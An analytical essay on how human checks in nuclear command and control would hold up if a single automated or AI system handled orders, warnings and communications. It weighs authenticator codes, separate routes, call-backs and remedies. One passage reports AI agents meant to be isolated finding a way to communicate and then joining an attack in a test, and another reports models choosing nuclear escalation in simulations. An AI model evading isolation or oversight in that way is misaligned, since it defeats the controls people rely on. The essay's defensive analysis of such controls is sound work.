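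The first premise holds if "relies on" refers to whatever determines the result of the check, and not to everything the message passes through. On the broader reading it seems to fail, because the code in a launch order reaches the crew over the system's own routes, and the crew can still learn something from a match. The routes only deliver the code, while the result depends on the card in the safe, which the system has never touched. A crew can receive evidence through a component it doesn't trust, provided that the component couldn't have produced the evidence itself. One-time codes meet this standard even against a very capable AI, because computing power doesn't help anyone guess them.

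The check that caught the Soviet false alarm of 1983 relied on something outside the warning system, although the case looks like another exception. The system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the bunker near Moscow, decided that the alarm was probably false because an attack with only five missiles would have been illogical, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*. He rejected the report by looking at the report itself, but he judged it against what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start, which had not come from the warning system. The check was also fragile, because if the same fault had shown several hundred missiles, his reasoning would have given him no grounds for doubt.

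The second premise is harder to defend, because no system controls everything that people can see and hear. It is roughly true for an underground crew, whose members could learn very little about the outside world without the official network. It is less true for the president, who has aides, a window and an ordinary telephone.

Physically separate routes, with different cables, satellites and transmitters, protect against a fire, a cut cable or a broken transmitter. They do not protect against one program sending the same wrong message over all of them. For separation to help in that case, a person or device on at least one route must be able to compare the message with something else and refuse to send it.

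Components shown as separate on a diagram may also not be separate in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on another company. This happened during a hacking test in a developer's own computing environment, which is very different from a military network. Nothing public suggests that launch systems run such agents, and military engineers may separate their equipment much more strictly. The incident doesn't show that anything similar could happen in nuclear command, but it is a reason to test whether components are isolated before counting them as separate.

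Another way to break up the system's control would be to buy AI models from several companies, so that each could check the others' messages. This would catch mistakes that only one model makes. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and in the hypothetical they would all work from the same reports.

A King's College study, described in Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, put three companies' models through simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war, whereas GPT-5.2 started one in 14% of its games. None of the three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, ever chose accommodation, surrender or de-escalation, so using all three suppliers would not have added any variety on that point. The study tested decisions, not the checking of messages,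 so it is only loosely relevant here.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only identifies the checks that could work. People still have to carry them out. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours after a crew at Minot Air Force Base loaded them onto a plane by mistake. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists the checks that should have caught the error:

- Handlers in the storage area checked the missiles against a schedule that was out of date.
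- The ground crew moved the missiles without waiting for the inspection to finish.
- The ground crew also didn't look through the small windows that would have shown whether the warheads were real.
- A driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre looked them up.
- The navigator inspected only the wing that carried no live warheads.

If five people each independently miss an error one time in ten, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times. At Minot, the checks shared very little equipment, but everyone could assume that somebody else had looked. The airmen had also replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. An automated system that is nearly always right would probably encourage people to rely on earlier checks in the same way, since they would rarely find anything wrong.

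### An order that nobody gave

Suppose the system sends out a complete launch order even though the president has said nothing. The president's card doesn't stop it, because no one has asked him to identify himself, and the crews can't tell that this step was skipped.

The sealed authenticators in the crews' safes can stop the order only if the system has never handled the codes. The system would then have to guess, and a guess at a random six-digit code would match one time in a million. If the code didn't match, the crews would reject the order no matter how many routes it came by.

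A system that drafts whole messages would be fastest if it also stored the codes, because an officer would no longer have to open a packet and type them in. Crews would still break their seals and find a match, but the match would show only that the message came from the system. The emergency tape of 1971 had the same weakness because the day's code word was already on it.

To avoid this, an officer has to add the code after confirming the president's identity. But once the officer enters it, the system has a valid code. If that code is just a random number printed in advance, it will authenticate any text that arrives with it, including an order for the wrong strike plan.

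The one-time formula from Johansson's slides would close the gap, because an officer could work it out on a pocket calculator with no connection to anything else. Suppose the sealed packet contains the secret numbers 7 and 4, and everyone divides by 11. For plan 3, the officer calculates 7 + 3 × 4 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8, and appends 8 to the message. If a fault changes the order to plan 5, the crew uses its own copy of the packet to calculate 7 + 5 × 4 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 5, and rejects the message because 5 is not 8. A usable code would need a much larger prime than 11, and the number for the order would have to cover the plan, the launch time and everything else that matters.

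Duplicate routes don't protect against an order that nobody gave, because they would all deliver the same order. Requiring a second source helps if that source is outside the system, but not if the rule accepts any second transmitter, because the system controls that too.

The conference held with the president before a launch order is a strength of the present arrangement, because its members can ask questions and notice odd answers. Senior officers might argue that no machine could skip it. However, the members will usually be speaking to the president over a communications link, which the system controls in the hypothetical. Knight-Boyle lists the places from which the president might join, including the bunker under the White House, Air Force One, a helicopter and a motorcade. The president's card would still identify him if the officers had the correct response on paper. If they read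 it from a screen that the system runs, the system would control both the response they hear and the one they check it against.

The crews are not in the conference and can't tell whether it took place. The conference protects them only if its members hold something that a valid message needs, such as the sealed packet. Otherwise, the crews would see the same message whether the officers had a thorough discussion with the president or none at all.

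### A genuine order based on a false picture

Suppose the system reports an attack that isn't happening. The president believes the report and orders retaliation. He answers the challenge correctly from his card. An officer opens the packet and adds a valid code, the crews find a match, and every route delivers the same text. If a crew asks a second source whether the president gave the order, that source can truthfully confirm that he did.

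Every check has given the right result, because each tested only the order and the mistake is in the reasons for it. Keeping the codes away from the system, making them longer or storing them in better safes wouldn't help, since the president and his officers are using them as intended.

Knight-Boyle similarly thinks that the present system's locks, codes and two-person rules make a launch without the president's order extremely unlikely, but that preventing a launch based on miscalculation or misunderstanding depends on people. In the hypothetical, those people would need information from outside the single system, but the system would have replaced those outside sources.

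Having both satellites and radars wouldn't solve this, because the president would see their data only after the system had combined it. A fault in that step could make both appear to show the same attack, as in 1979.

AI might still be better than people at spotting false messages and faulty sensors. Agahi makes a good case that analysts may struggle to process a growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data fast enough in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers studying the raw data would fail to recognize one false warning in 10, and an AI system one in 100. Replacing the officers with the AI would then cut the number of unrecognized false warnings by a factor of 10.

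But keeping both would be better still. If the officers have their own access to the data and their errors are independent of the AI's, only one false warning in 1,000 will get past both. If the officers see only the AI's conclusion, they can add little, and the figure stays close to one in 100. The AI's accuracy is therefore a good reason to add it to the warning system, but not to remove the other ways of checking a warning.

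The figure of one in 100 would also come from tests with faulty sensors and odd signals. It wouldn't measure how often the AI produces a false warning that no sensor supports, or how it copes with data designed to mislead it. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that such data could make the kind of AI systems then in wide use misidentify things with high confidence. They also described automation bias, in which people surrender their judgement to a machine. An officer who has already read "attack confirmed" may look at the raw data less carefully than one who hasn't, so the officer's errors may not stay independent of the AI's even if both have access to that data.

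Shanahan is more worried about AI outside the formal nuclear system. An analyst might use a chatbot to help assess an enemy's intentions, and the president might later rely on that assessment without knowing that AI had shaped it. Shanahan recommends that anyone who uses generative AI, meaning software that produces text or images, for an assessment that supports nuclear planning should have to disclose it. Disclosure would take almost no effort and would help officers recognize when two reports came from the same model, but not whether either report was true.

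### A message that never arrives

A code can show that a message is genuine, but it can't make the message arrive. *Nuclear Command and Control* makes this point about attackers who block a well-protected channel, and it also applies to a system that fails to send a message. Suppose the president identifies himself with his card and gives an order, and the system reports the order as sent although no crew has received it. The card has worked as intended, but the crews leave their authenticators sealed because they have no message to compare with them.

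Duplicate routes protect well against broken links, but a fault in the system that runs them can block them all. If the system fails to send one order in 100 and has three routes that each deliver nine messages out of ten, about 11 genuine orders in 1,000 would go missing. A fourth route of the same quality would reduce that to about 10 if it ran inside the system, or to about one if it ran outside.

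A second-source rule makes this failure more likely, since losing either the order or its confirmation stops a launch. When both come through the same system, the rule still adds this risk but provides almost no protection.

A lost cancellation may be worse than a lost order. Suppose the president orders a strike for a set time and changes his mind before then. If the cancellation doesn't arrive, the crews will carry out an order that passed every check, and nothing in their safes can show that he has withdrawn it. Commanders could make orders lapse unless the president renewed them shortly before launch. A lost message would then prevent a strike instead of causing one, but an enemy who disrupted communications for a few minutes could also prevent a strike the president still wanted.

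Regular test messages can help crews notice when communication stops. The patrol aircraft that DeCosta flew in received coded groups at least every 15 minutes, so the crew would have known from a long gap that something was wrong. In the hypothetical, a person at the command centre could add a code from a printed sheet to each routine message. If the messages stopped, the crews would know that the system had failed, but not whether they had missed an order. They also couldn't use these messages to detect a fault that affected only launch orders or cancellations.

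One of the better arguments for automation is that it can also reduce lost messages. Horowitz and colleagues thought it could help deliver orders in time after damage to the communications network. Software could try many routes faster than a person could. If broken links are much more common than faults in the automated system itself, crews may receive more genuine orders with automation than without it. A route outside the system would still be worth having, in case the system itself fails to deliver an order.

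### A call-back that the system answers

A crew that doubts an order might call the command centre at a number it already had. But if the system that sent the order also connects the call, the crew can't be sure who or what will answer. A text reply saying "confirmed" could come from the same software. A familiar voice would be only slightly better evidence, because AI can imitate voices well.

The president's card doesn't help the crew, because they lack the information needed to check it. A sealed authenticator could help if the crew had a separate one for replies. The crew would request a code specific to the order, and an officer at the command centre would work it out from paper. The system could relay the request and the code but couldn't produce the code itself.

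This would prove that an officer with the right packet had answered, but he might still be wrong. If he looked at a screen to see whether the president had given the order, the crew would learn only what the system had displayed. He would need to have been on the call with the president, or to ask somebody who was. The crew should therefore ask him whether he heard the president give the order, rather than whether the order is valid.

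Calling by both telephone and radio adds no protection if the system handles both. A call to a different command centre helps only if the line is outside the system and the people there have their own reason to believe the order. The New York Fed's query to Bangladesh Bank failed the first condition because it went to computers the thieves had already broken into.

The results for all four cases look like this.

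| Check | Order nobody gave | Genuine order, false picture | Order or cancellation withheld | Call-back answered through the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's card | Fails, unless a valid message needs something released after the card check | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sealed authenticator | Works if the system never handles the codes and the code covers the text | Fails | Fails | Works if replies have their own codes, but the officer may be misinformed |
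| Duplicate routes | Fail | Fail | Work only if one route is outside the system | Fail |
| Second source | Works only if it is outside the system | Works only if it has its own information about the attack | Makes a lost order more likely | Works only if it is outside the system |

The false picture is the worst case, because the first three checks fail and the second source helps only if it provides evidence about the attack itself. Confirming that the president gave the order, as the Navy's rule apparently required, would not be enough.

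### What the remedies cost

**Codes kept off the network.** Keeping codes on paper is the remedy for an order that nobody gave. It is also the easiest to adopt, because US crews already have sealed cards. However, it slows drafting and leads to copying errors. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the weapons laboratories found that people couldn't use passwords of more than twelve digits under battlefield conditions. A six-digit code is well within that limit, but people would still get some of them wrong.

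If the officer sending an order and the crew member receiving it each miscopy one digit in 1,000, the crew would reject about one genuine order in 84 because of a copying error. A second person who caught nine errors in ten would reduce this to about one in 840. Repeating the message would help if the crew made the mistake, but not if the officer had entered the wrong code. Opening the packet, doing the calculation and checking it might take an extra minute, which would roughly double the time needed to draft and send an order. The airborne command posts would also need their own packets, and somebody would have to guard them.

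**A human-operated voice path.** Guarding against lost messages and false replies requires a voice route that people run themselves, with telephones or radios that share no software with the main system. At two minutes per call, one officer would need ten minutes to reach the five crews of a missile squadron, while five officers calling at the same time would need two. Submarines could listen to such a route but could not safely reply.

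How many genuine orders are lost depends on what the voice path is for. If crews must hear a voice confirmation before they launch, and the line works 95% of the time, about 51 genuine orders in 1,000 would fail even if the coded message almost always arrived. If the voice path is only a backup for delivering and cancelling orders, a broken line loses no genuine orders unless the main system has also failed. But a backup does not stop a false order by itself. Someone at the command centre would have to notice the false order and call to cancel it before the launch time, using a code that the crews could check.

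People also have to know how to use the voice path. RAND concluded that staff in non-nuclear command need the skills to challenge what machines produce and to keep working when systems degrade. Crews would lose those skills if the voice path went unused for years, so they would have to practise with it regularly, which would take time from their other training.

**Direct access to sensor sites.** To catch a false picture, officers need to be able to ask radar and satellite stations what their equipment has detected. Officers ended the 1979 false alarm this way after six minutes. The call must not pass through the automated system, and station staff must be able to read their sensors without that system's software. Calling one radar and one satellite station would be better than calling two radars, since each type of sensor can make its own kinds of mistakes.

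This remedy takes the most time. Knight-Boyle reports that a radar could pick up a missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site. Suppose an officer then spends two minutes on the telephone, and the decision, message and launch take as long as in the earlier example. The American land-based missiles would leave 21 to 26 minutes after a launch from Russia, with four to nine minutes to spare instead of 13 to 18.

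If a missile came from a nearby submarine, there would probably be no time for this check. The president would have to act without it or wait and rely on the country's own submarines at sea. If the line to a station were dead, officers would also have to decide what that meant. In 1961 they took dead lines as a possible sign of attack.

**Separate ownership of ordering and reporting.** One organization could run the system that sends orders while another runs the system that reports events. The two systems should have different suppliers, maintenance staff and software updates, so that a mistake by one owner doesn't affect both. The present network is partly separated in this way. Knight-Boyle describes satellite ground stations sending warnings straight to Colorado Springs, Omaha and the Pentagon, so no single headquarters decides what the others see. But all three receive the same satellite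 data, so wrong data would reach all of them even if each had a different owner.

Separate ownership also keeps the ordering system from being the only source of evidence about its own performance. The reporting organization could collect receipts from the crews and tell the president which had received an order or a cancellation. That would expose a withheld message within minutes, at least for crews that could reply.

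If the two organizations keep separate warning displays, they will sometimes disagree. If each display independently shows 99 out of 100 real attacks, the two will differ in about two real attacks out of 100. Officers would need a rule for those cases, which would involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, and discussing the difference would use up the president's time. The military would also lose some of the speed and convenience of a shared network and have to pay to maintain two systems. The second system would add very little benefit if both organizations bought their software from the same supplier.
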